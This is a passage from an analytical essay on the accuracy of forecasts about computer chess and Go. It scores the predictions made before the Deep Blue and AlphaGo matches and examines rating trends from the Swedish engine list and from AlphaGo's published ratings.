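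This larger collection also gives better evidence of selection bias than the chess forecasts do. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave times shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. But in a 1972 survey of computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that this survey had about ten times as many respondents as there are early statements. The famous optimists were probably unusual among their colleagues, and the same may have been true in chess.

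Retelling has also made some early forecasts look worse. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016) found that Minsky had denied saying it and that the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had ties to that circle of futurists, so collectors from another field might have found quite different forecasts.

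Predictions of AI often fall 16 to 25 years ahead, but only one of the 22 chess and Go forecasts with a known starting date does, while 14 gave ten years or less. One likely reason is feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala consider among the most important conditions for good expert judgment. Chess programmers saw new results every year, whereas someone predicting human-level AI could go a whole career without learning anything about their accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the field.

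Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that Russell and Norvig succeeded where most AI forecasters failed because chess had a widely accepted measure of performance. But Go had a measure too, in its playing grades, and most forecasters still predicted dates that were too late. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" fits the two games better. Grind is progress from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, while insight is progress that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. By the late 1980s, chess programmers mostly needed more speed. Go programmers needed new methods, and a forecaster working from Zen's grades in 2012 could not have known when the next one would arrive.

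## Odds given before the matches

Someone forecasting a match a few weeks away knows the players, the rules and the date, and only has to judge which side is stronger, not guess when a new method will arrive. Before the chess matches, people mostly predicted a winner or a final score. By 2016 forecasting websites were recording probabilities, which makes the accuracy of the Go forecasts easier to measure.

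### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov expected to win the February 1996 match 4–2, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017), which takes the figure from his book *Deep Thinking*. Keene forecast the same score, which was the final result. Levy told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and said he would stake his life on it.

IBM's team was more hopeful. Four days before the match, the team's manager, C. J. Tan, expected it to be very close and gave Deep Blue "a very good chance of winning" (Macklin 1996, *IBM supercomputer to take on world chess champion Kasparov*). In an interview with Horgan three weeks after the match (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, said he had felt strongly that it would be as good as Kasparov. He recalled that other people's predictions had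 ranged from 6–0 for Kasparov to a big win for Deep Blue.

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, and after three games the score was level. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Kasparov should beat computer* (1996) then reported that Kasparov was still the favorite, and that experts thought computers would need another five to ten years to beat the top human "handily". Deep Blue beat him fifteen months later, but only by a point. If "handily" means by a clear margin, Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik in 2006 falls roughly within the experts' range.

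Before the 1997 rematch, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). They expected this because he had worked out the machine's weaknesses by the end of the 1996 match and won the last two games. He had also just won a very strong tournament. In *Mind-bending*, Keene (1997) again forecast 4–2, because he thought computers calculated superbly but planned badly. The US Chess Federation (1997) wrote that experts still favored Kasparov. Robert Levinson, a computer scientist who worked on chess programs, was confident that Kasparov would win, according to UC Santa Cruz campus news.

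According to Berman's summary, *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* (2023), expert commentators "unanimously" predicted an easy win for Kasparov, and one predicted that he would win every game. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing within weeks of the match, said only that "most" expected an easy win, which is probably more accurate. Tan again disagreed, telling Discover's *Deeper Blue?* that he had "very high confidence that we will do very well", which is not quite a prediction of winning.

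None of these people gave a probability, but Monty Newborn, who was in charge of the officials at the rematch, gave ratings. Comeau reports in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that Newborn rated Deep Blue at 2,700 on its 1996 results, added at least 60 points for its doubled speed, and rated Kasparov at around 2,800. A 40-point deficit means an expected score of 0.44 a game. If half the games are drawn, Deep Blue then has a 24% chance of winning a six-game match and a 21% chance of tying it. If the expected result is instead 4–2 to Kasparov, the same calculation gives Deep Blue about a 5% chance of winning. Deep Blue won, so the Brier scores are 0.58 for Newborn's ratings and 0.90 for the 4–2 forecast. The second score is a little unfair to Keene, who may have been less sure of the margin than the calculation assumes.

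Most forecasters were judging Deep Blue as it was in 1996, but IBM had spent the year since then preparing in secret. It rebuilt the chess chips, hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to find faults in the machine's play, and did a lot of work on how it evaluated positions. Keene knew about the upgrade but thought what Kasparov had learned would matter more. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial chess programs.

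Even so, the result doesn't show that Kasparov was the wrong favorite. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the last after a well-known opening blunder. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played the better chess. Someone who gave him a 60% chance may have been about right, but people who predicted an easy win for him probably underestimated how strong Deep Blue had become.

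### The news about Fan Hui

On 22 December 2015 Metaculus, a website that combines the public's probability forecasts, opened a question on whether a program would beat a professional Go player in 2016. DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo's October win over Fan Hui until 27 January 2016. The forecast rose to about 90% after the announcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives the earlier figure as 30%, while others have put it at about 20%.

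Metaculus's own score for the crowd supports the higher figure. The site scores each forecast as 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, and averages this over the time the question was open. A constant 50% scores 0, and certainty in the correct outcome scores 100. Metaculus's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) had 131 forecasters and a crowd score of −4.4, slightly worse than a constant 50%.

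The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. If the crowd's forecast was 90% throughout the later period, it must have averaged about 27% in the earlier one. If it had averaged 20%, the crowd would have scored about −19 even if it had been completely certain after the news. The forecast could still have been at 20% at some point.

A 30% forecast for 2016 was not especially pessimistic, because the question covered a single year and required DeepMind or another team to arrange a match. Someone who expected a program to succeed in 2018 should have given a low number. Go players seem to have been more doubtful than the Metaculus crowd. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan, had expected Fan to win, as had Fan himself. Manning said Go players had thought programs would need about ten more years to reach professional level. Both men were interviewed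 for the journal Nature, and Scientific American reprinted the interviews as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

### Who would beat Lee Sedol?

The same interviews also covered the March match. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, at first thought the challengers could have no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. After hearing more about AlphaGo, she gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver of DeepMind said his team would be "very disappointed" to lose, but that people had tricks the program could not train against.

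Lee Sedol expected to win easily. Kirby wrote in a Go forum thread, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, that Lee had said in one interview that he had about an 80% chance in each game, and in a later one that he would be disappointed to lose even once. An 80% chance in each game gives a 94% chance of winning the match and a 33% chance of winning it 5–0.

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Bart Selman were more cautious and gave no odds for the match. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Russell said that the best human was considerably stronger than Fan, but that he could not confidently predict that people would stay ahead for much longer. Selman thought superhuman Go was probably within reach.

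The forum thread included a poll, which now shows 113 votes. Of these voters, 80 picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo and ten thought the match was too close to call. Some people voted after the result was known. Uberdude then congratulated the seven people who had correctly picked 4–1 to AlphaGo (Uberdude, pookpooi and Lucian, 2016), but the poll now shows twelve. Without the extra five, 17% of voters backed AlphaGo. Voters may have given AlphaGo a better chance than 17%, because a group who all thought Lee was a 60–40 favorite would all have voted for him. But 64 of Lee's 80 votes were for a 5–0 or 4–1 win, so most of his supporters probably didn't expect a close match.

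Kirby also estimated AlphaGo's chances from player ratings. Professionals who had studied its games against Fan reportedly thought that it would be a "scary" opponent for Lee in two years. Fan was rated 3,053 and Lee 3,533. Kirby started AlphaGo at Fan's rating, assumed that it would close the 480-point gap steadily over two years, and added 100 points for five months of progress. That would have placed AlphaGo about 200th in the world, with roughly a 1% chance of winning the match. The starting point was probably too low, because AlphaGo had beaten Fan 5–0. Kirby also had little confidence in the result, and added that AlphaGo might already be the best player in the world.

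In *Human vs Machine*, the French computer scientists Cauwet and Teytaud ranked Fan between 600th and 700th in the world and reported that a player like Lee would have beaten the October version comfortably. DeepMind's engineers accepted this but said the current version was much more powerful. Cauwet and Teytaud pointed out that only DeepMind could test that claim before the match, and concluded that its optimistic prediction might prove reliable.

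### Schaeffer's analogy with chess

Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the champion checkers program Chinook, said in the Scientific American interviews that he would bet on Lee. He reasoned from chess, where Deep Blue's predecessor had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989, eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that had learned very quickly but lacked experience, which had mattered a lot in chess and checkers.

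AlphaGo went from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months, about a nineteenth of the time that chess had taken. The analogy with chess failed because progress in the two games depended on different things. Deep Thought was about 300 points behind Kasparov in 1990, and its successors gained roughly 40 points a year, mostly from faster chips that the team had to design. At that pace, AlphaGo would have needed twelve years to climb from Fan's rating to Lee's. But DeepMind could strengthen AlphaGo by training its networks further, without building a new machine, so there was little reason to expect progress as slow as in chess.

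Schaeffer thought that the gap had "shrunk enormously" and that AlphaGo might beat the top players within a year or two, so he wasn't applying the eight years literally, and his date was at most about two years late. His point about experience was partly right, since Lee did find a weakness in the fourth game. Schaeffer also had good reason to know how much a program can improve between two matches, because he had described such an improvement in his account of Deep Blue.

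### The crowds and the doubters

Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website similar to Metaculus, opened its question on the match on 2 February. On 8 March, the day before the first game, its forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus gave 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for a month. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) now displays a final forecast of 98% from 571 forecasters, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had won the first two games and needed one more to win the match.

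Some individual forecasters gave AlphaGo much lower odds than the crowd did. On Good Judgment Open, a superforecaster named Jean-Pierre first put its chance of winning at 10%, then lowered it to 5%, and gave a 65–75% chance that Lee would win 5–0. This was among the five forecasts he was most confident about, out of roughly fifty. He used almost the same analogy as Schaeffer. He counted nine years between a chess computer's first win against an International Master and Kasparov's defeat, and thought five months was far too short for a similar leap in Go. He also relied on a commentary by Myungwan Kim, who argued that AlphaGo timed its moves badly and could not reach the top by playing mostly against itself.

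Jean-Pierre's most specific argument was that Fan would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two against AlphaGo. Fan played AlphaGo ten times, and both wins came in the faster, informal games. If he would score 20% against AlphaGo and 10% against Lee, the Elo formula puts AlphaGo about 140 points below Lee, with a 17% chance of winning a five-game match. That is more than three times Jean-Pierre's forecast, even without allowing for improvement since October. If Fan would score only 5% against Lee, AlphaGo's chance falls to 4%. Jean-Pierre's forecast was therefore possible on his evidence, but it depended on a rough guess about games that Fan and Lee never played.

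Another user asked Jean-Pierre why DeepMind would schedule the match for March, rather than April or May, and offer a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose. He preferred not to read too much into this. His caution was reasonable, because IBM's team had also sounded confident before the 1996 match, which it lost. But only DeepMind had measured the new version's strength, and it had less reason to hurry if the program was still weak.

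A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo an 8% chance of winning. Asked about a bet that would pay $2 if Lee won and lose $3 if AlphaGo won, this forecaster agreed that it was attractive but declined to make it. At 8%, the bet had an expected profit of $1.60. The forecaster added that the site was technically a game and that the 8% was partly "playing the game". An honest probability gives the best expected Brier score, but someone who wants to finish far ahead of a crowd may gain from exaggerating a disagreement with it. The 8% may therefore overstate how much this forecaster doubted AlphaGo.

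### What did the superforecasters say?

These forecasts came up again in 2021, in a debate about whether AI progress is abrupt. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He said he had agreed with them at the time and changed his mind afterwards. A reader checked the two websites, found forecasts of 65% and 64%, and suggested treating the 20% claim as false.

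Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on either site. As he remembered it, superforecasters in particular had said about 20%, and he linked to one example. He said he would be surprised if he had misremembered, because he had bet his own money on the match. Someone else suggested that he might be thinking of the Metaculus forecast from before the news about Fan. In that case, AlphaGo would still have surprised the forecasters, but in January rather than March.

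The correction is right about the two crowds, but it doesn't establish what superforecasters thought. At least two of them, Jean-Pierre and the other doubter, were well below 20%. They are not a fair sample, because another user had picked them out to ask why they disagreed so strongly with everyone else. On Metaculus, 20% was a fairly common answer, but more than 80% of forecasters gave a higher one. Nobody in the debate produced an average for superforecasters alone, so Yudkowsky's claim remains unconfirmed.

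How surprising AlphaGo's win looks depends on when the forecasts were made. Hassabis called it a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted", which is true of the dates people gave in 2014 and 2015. By the eve of the match, though, both crowds thought AlphaGo would probably win. Whether the program also broke from the earlier trend depends on its rating rather than on who was surprised.

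### Scoring the Go forecasts

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **A program beats a professional in 2016** | | |
| Metaculus, before the Fan Hui news | about 30% | 0.49 |
| Metaculus, after the news | 90% | 0.01 |
| **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** | | |
| Good Judgment Open, 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus, 8 March | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee | 50% | 0.25 |
| Superforecasters, as Yudkowsky recalled | 20% | 0.64 |
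| Second superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
| Lee Sedol, from 80% a game | 5.8% | 0.89 |
| Jean-Pierre | 5% | 0.90 |
| **Lee wins at least one of the last three games** | | |
| Metaculus, after two games | 25% | 0.56 |

All three events happened. The crowds forecast more accurately than the individuals, but a single match can't show who generally forecasts better. If Lee had won, Jean-Pierre would have scored 0.0025 and the Good Judgment Open crowd 0.42.

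AlphaGo's 4–1 win alone is weak evidence that the crowd underrated it. If AlphaGo had the same chance in every game, the crowd's 65% chance of winning the best-of-five match means a 58% chance in each game, or a lead of 57 Elo points. The 4–1 score fits a lead of 241 points, but a player with a 58% chance in each game wins at least four out of five 31% of the time.

The forecasters also probably did not expect such an even contest. After AlphaGo won the first two games, 73 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and together gave Lee a 25% chance. If AlphaGo's chance had been 58% a game, Lee's chance of winning at least one of the three would have been 80%. The 25% forecast implies that he had only about a 9% chance in each game, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points for AlphaGo. The crowd was too pessimistic about Lee,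 who won the fourth game.

A jump from 57 points to 400 after two games makes sense if people had thought that one side was much stronger but were unsure which. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 65% chance that AlphaGo would win 90% of its games against Lee, and a 35% chance that it would win only 10%. Before the match, this forecaster gives AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, just as the crowd did. After AlphaGo wins two games, the forecaster is 99% sure that it is the stronger player, and gives Lee a 28% chance of winning at least one of the last three games, close to the 25% on Metaculus.

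Other forecasts from before the match fit this reading. Jean-Pierre and most of Lee's supporters in the forum poll expected a one-sided result, and Uberdude was mainly unsure how much AlphaGo had improved since October. Expecting a one-sided match was sensible, because a program that is improving quickly doesn't stay near any one person's level for long.

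## The rating record of chess programs

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997. Judging whether its strength changed as abruptly as the result requires knowing how good chess machines already were and how fast they had been improving.

### From beginner to Deep Blue

The table gives the rating of the best machine in each period. The first rating, about 800 (a beginner's level) in 1957, comes from Moravec's graph. It is the least reliable, because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could not find a source for it. The ratings from 1966 to 1988 come from Hsu and colleagues. The last is Deep Blue's performance rating against Kasparov, converted to the US scale.

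| Period | Machine at the end of it | Rating, start to end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1966 | MacHack-6 | 800 to 1,500 | 78 |
| 1966–1979 | CHESS 4.x | 1,500 to 2,000 | 38 |
| 1979–1983 | Belle | 2,000 to 2,200 | 50 |
| 1983–1988 | Deep Thought | 2,200 to 2,600 | 80 |
| 1988–1997 | Deep Blue | 2,600 to 2,960 | 40 |

The first rate could be far too high. Estimated ratings for programs of the 1950s and 1960s commonly range from 800 to 1,200, and a program that started at 1,200 would have gained only 33 points a year.

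Deep Thought departed furthest from the trend. The best machines gained 41 points a year from 1966 to 1983, and at that rate they would have reached about 2,400 in 1988. Deep Thought's rating of 2,600, which covers only its games at full speed, was nearly five years ahead of that. Its official rating in 1990 was 2,552, less than two years ahead of the trend. Deep Blue then improved on Deep Thought at almost exactly the old rate, though luck in the 1997 match makes this estimate uncertain by 11 points a year in either direction.

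### The Swedish list

These early ratings come from a few machines playing different opponents. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept a more uniform record from 1984 to 2023. Its members ran thousands of games at tournament speed between commercial programs on standard computers.

The top program's year-end rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,502 in 2018, an average of 55 points a year. AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, which would have required a gain of about 600 points in a single year. Only one jump stood out, in 2008, and it equalled four years of progress.

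The program Deep Rybka 3 finished 2008 with a rating of 3,238, which was 303 points above the previous year's leader. Ratings had risen by 57 points a year since 1984, so 246 of the 303 points were above that trend, equal to 4.3 years' progress at the same rate.

The SSDF also introduced a new test computer that year. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs had run on an Athlon PC with a single 1,200 MHz processor. The new machine had four processor cores at twice the clock speed, eight times the memory and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one, according to the hardware log of SSDF (2019).

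*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) separated the effect of the new computer from that of Rybka 3. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when the computer changed. Two other rating lists, whose testers had kept their old hardware, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, but by roughly 120 points less than the Swedish list. That leaves about 180 points for Rybka itself. Without the new computer, the discontinuity would have been just over two years.

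The hardware part of the jump depended more on when the testers upgraded their computers than on the chess programs. Faster PCs had been on sale for years, but they could not affect the ratings until the SSDF used one. While the SSDF was still testing on the Athlon, the top rating rose by only 38 points a year, mostly because of better software.

After the jump, progress on the list stopped for five years. The leader's rating in 2012 was 3,221, close to the 3,218 that the pre-2008 trend predicts. Rybka and the new computer therefore delivered about four years of progress early, and the developers of other programs needed those years to catch up.

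Changes in rating method can also produce false jumps. In early 2012, all the top programs on one of the other lists lost around 200 points at once, although the software had not become worse. Grace concluded that the testers had probably adjusted their calculations.

### Why program ratings drift from the human scale

Games between programs do not produce ratings on the human scale, so the SSDF used tournament games against Swedish players to set the general level of its list. It had to lower that level seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in total, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*.

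The Swedish Chess Computer Association made its last and largest cut to the ratings on its list, of 100 points, in August 2000. The statistician Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, quotes the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, on the reasons. Karlsson explained that the level of the list still depended on 337 games that programs had played against people between 1987 and 1991, and that the best programs had recently done worse against people than their ratings predicted.

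Games between similar programs tend to exaggerate the differences in their strength. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the programs all relied on the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, so the SSDF list rated the best programs too high and the worst too low compared with human players. A programmer can also run thousands of games against an older commercial program to find and exploit holes in its stored openings. As Sonas points out, this raises the new program's rating on the list but helps much less against people.

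Sonas also measured the programs' performance rating against human opponents, which was 2,444 in 1995–1997, 2,647 in 1998–2000 and 2,709 in 2001–2003. Between the last two periods, programs gained only 62 points against people, while the top programs gained about 200 on the Swedish list. By 2003 the list may therefore have been too high again, by about 140 points.

Games against people don't give a single clear rating either, because a program's rating depends partly on which people it plays. In 2003 the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas (2003) calculated that its performance rating was 2,740 in one and 2,620 in the other, where the field was about 120 points weaker. He also found that the strongest programs did worse than the rating formula predicts against much weaker people and better than it predicts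 against players rated above 2,600.

### 1997 or 2006?

The argument for dating the overtaking to 1997 is that Deep Blue beat the world champion that year in a match under normal tournament conditions. But the match lasted only six games, and Deep Blue used hundreds of special-purpose chips. At the end of that year, the best program on the SSDF list, HIARCS 6.0, had a rating of 2,418 on an ordinary PC. Deep Blue's performance was about 2,860 on the FIDE scale, some 440 points higher. At the list's average rate of progress, a gain of that size takes eight years, which explains most of the gap between the two dates.

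AI Impacts prefers 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list using the old single-processor Athlon. That was higher than Kasparov's record of 2,851 and the 2,882 that Carlsen reached eight years later. But this comparison is only valid if the Swedish list and human ratings are on the same scale. If the list was still 140 points too high, Rybka 1.2 was really at about 2,760, and a PC program did not pass Kasparov's record until 2008. The jump in 2008 was big enough that a program would have passed his record even if the list was 300 points too high.

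Matches between people and programs also suggest that programs overtook the best players some years after 1997. Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, counted seven drawn matches in a row between state-of-the-art programs and players rated at least 2,700. The Kibitzer (2003) notes that Kasparov played two of the three most recent draws and Kramnik played the other. Programs were already pulling ahead of lower-ranked players, but another Sonas article, quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*, found no sign that the world's top 200 were losing ground.

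Sonas concluded that computers would not necessarily pass the best humans, and that if they did, it might take many years. His own figures suggested it would happen sooner. He estimated that programs had been about 300 points behind a decade before, so they had drawn level by gaining an average of 30 points a year. At that rate they would have been 90 points ahead by 2006. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that the balance was "finally tipping" towards the machines. The next year the commercial program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, which is consistent with a 120-point lead.

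Both 1997 and 2006 are defensible dates because they mark different events. A machine first won a match against the world champion in 1997, and ordinary chess software became stronger than every human in 2006, give or take about two years.

### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts estimates a crossing time of about 49 years, from the beginner-level program of 1957 to Rybka in 2006. If the end point is Deep Blue's match win, the crossing took 40 years. The start date is uncertain too, because a chart by L. Stephen Coles, which also gives no sources, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. Using that date would extend the 49-year estimate to 56 years.

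The uncertainty about the 1950s matters less for the upper part of the human range. Special-purpose machines took 14 years to get from master level, which Belle reached in 1983, to Deep Blue's victory. PC programs took 13 years to rise from 2,235 on the SSDF list in 1993 to 2,902 in 2006. Different programmers using much cheaper hardware repeated the climb about a decade later at nearly the same speed, so the pace probably did not depend on something peculiar to IBM's project.

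The data for PC programs also have weaknesses. AI Impacts took the yearly ratings from a secondhand table and did not check them against the original lists. The widely used chart in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) is also secondhand. Its compilers copied the leaders for 1985 to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video because they could not get the data in another format. Copying errors of 20 or 30 points could easily have gone unnoticed, but they are too small to hide a jump equal to ten years of progress.

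### Where programs stand in 2026

Programs kept improving long after they had passed every human. In May 2023 the neural-network program Lc0 became the first to exceed 3,600 on the Swedish list, with 3,610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The SSDF stopped publishing the list at the end of that year. On 27 November 2026 the tester Pohl (2026) rated Stockfish 19, the latest release of a leading free program, at 3,905 and a newer development version at 3,920.

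Carlsen's 2,882 is still the highest human rating. Lc0's rating is 728 points higher and Stockfish 19's is 1,023 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player of Carlsen's strength who never won could expect one draw in about 34 games with the smaller gap and one in about 180 with the larger. People are unlikely to play enough games against engines to show which estimate is closer. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he does not think these ratings still correspond to human ones.

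A program's rating also depends on the kind of chess it plays. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes lists for two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. Stockfish 18 is rated 4,093 on one and 3,829 on the other.

Draws make it harder and harder to measure progress at this level. Pohl starts test games from openings chosen to reduce draws, but 63% of the latest 39,000 games were still drawn. White won all but 41 of the rest. Stockfish gained 94 points on Pohl's list between June 2023 and September 2026, or about 30 a year. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that no player will ever pass about 4,000, because a strong enough player can always draw. The reasoning is plausible, but the 4,000 figure means little without a specified rating list, since several programs are already above it on the first of Banks's lists.

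### What was sudden in 1997

Deep Blue's scores against Kasparov imply a rating 120 points below his in 1996 and 58 points above it in 1997. If Kasparov was equally strong in both matches, the machine gained 178 points in fifteen months, whereas progress at 40 points a year would have added 50. The extra 128 points equal about three years' progress, but they are less than the standard error of the difference between two six-game matches, about 140 points. Some of the extra gain was probably real, because IBM's team had upgraded the machine between the matches, but the gain was far smaller than the jumps AI Impacts looks for, which equal ten years' progress.

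Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 was a sudden public event, but steady gains can look abrupt, for example when a modest improvement turns a loss into a win between two nearly equal players. The ratings of PC programs did not jump in 1997. The leader on the SSDF list gained 81 points that year, slightly more than usual, and was still almost 400 points below Kasparov.

The ratings of special-purpose machines can also be explained without a break in the trend. Extending the old trend of 41 points a year from Deep Thought's rating of 2,600 gives about 2,960 by May 1997, which matches Deep Blue's performance, although such close agreement is partly luck.

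## The rating record of Go programs and the dispute over AlphaGo

The rating record of Go programs consists of grades from online servers, handicap games against people, and ratings that DeepMind calculated for its own programs. Nobody kept a rating list for Go programs like the Swedish one for chess. Whether AlphaGo broke the earlier trend depends a good deal on which of these records is used to measure that trend.

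### Go programs before AlphaGo

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, for a thesis on pattern recognition. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could not establish how well it played, but concluded that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. That date is based on informed guesses, some of them by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

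Handtalk played at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997, and Zen reached 1 dan in 2009, a gain of six grades in a little over eleven years. According to computer-go.info, Monte Carlo tree search made extra processors useful again during that period, because a program can easily divide its trial games among them. Zen gained four more grades in three years and was 5 dan by 2012.

Progress against professionals was slower after that. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap a year later. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi with three stones. The handicap in these wins fell by one stone in four years, but winning once with three stones doesn't prove that Zen needed all three, and the professionals were former champions in their sixties.

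Go programmers took up deep neural networks in late 2014. By January 2016, Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, had a solid 5 dan grade on the KGS server, two or three grades better than a few months earlier. An experimental version of another program, Zen, reportedly with neural networks added, briefly played in the 7 dan range. Other teams were improving quickly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo's ratings and hardware

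DeepMind named the first two versions of AlphaGo after their opponents, so "AlphaGo Fan" is the program that beat Fan Hui. The ratings for the four named versions come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., Nature, 2017). The single-machine rating comes from DeepMind's 2016 paper, and Crazy Stone's approximate rating comes from a Google DeepMind chart. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

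| Program | Date | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | not given | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | October 2015 | 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

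Running on a single machine, AlphaGo lost one of 500 games against other Go programs. Google reported that AlphaGo beat them even after giving them four free moves at the start.

Ratings based only on games between programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, as the Swedish chess list did. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high". Games against humans are a much weaker check on Master's rating. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, nearly all of them at 20 or 30 seconds a move. That result is good evidence of a lead of at least 500 points or so over those players, but it can't confirm Master's 1,360-point rating lead over Lee Sedol.

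DeepMind also disclosed in May 2017 that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap, and that Master was another three stones stronger. Dividing the rating gaps by three gives about 200 points a stone between Fan and Lee, and 370 between Lee and Master. The older European formula gives 249 points for one grade at 7 dan, so 250 points a stone is a reasonable rough conversion.

### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

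Comparing AlphaGo with the earlier programs requires putting its strength on the same scale as their grades. On computer-go.info's scale, Fan Hui's professional grade corresponds to 6⅔ dan, and the best professionals are at 9 dan. AlphaGo Fan won eight of its ten formal and informal games against him. That score fits a 241-point rating lead, or about one stone, which puts the program at around 7.6 dan. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1, which puts it one stone above him, at about 10 dan. AlphaGo Fan's rating was 595 points lower than AlphaGo Lee's, which also puts it at around 7.6 dan.

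Zen's grade of 5 dan in March 2012 is a convenient starting point. The table shows AlphaGo's lead over each earlier trend, measured in years of progress. A minus sign means AlphaGo was behind the trend.

| Earlier trend | Grades a year | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handtalk to Zen, 1997–2012 | 0.7 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| Zen's server grades, 2009–2012 | 1.3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
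| Zen's handicaps, 2012–2016 | 0.25 | +7 | +16 | +27 |

AlphaGo Lee was therefore anywhere from exactly on trend to 16 years ahead of it. Only the slowest trend puts it past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity, and that trend is based on two handicap games. Choosing different years can give even more extreme results. Professionals were still giving the best programs four stones in 2014, so a trend based only on games from 2012 to 2014 would show no progress, and any later improvement would count as infinitely many years of progress at that rate.

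The Master column is the least certain because it depends on DeepMind's figure for how many handicap stones separated its own programs. If that figure is roughly right, AlphaGo moved further ahead of every trend after beating Lee.

AlphaGo Fan looks further ahead when compared with rival programs than with a trend line. It was rated about 1,240 points, or five stones, above Crazy Stone, equal to 7, 4 or 20 years of progress at the three rates. But the server grades suggest a gap only about half as large. Games between programs may have exaggerated AlphaGo's lead, and the copy of Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested may have had less computing power than the programs that earned high grades online. The comparison with rivals also includes how far they had fallen behind the trend since 2012, which AI Impacts' measure leaves out.

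### "At least one decade"

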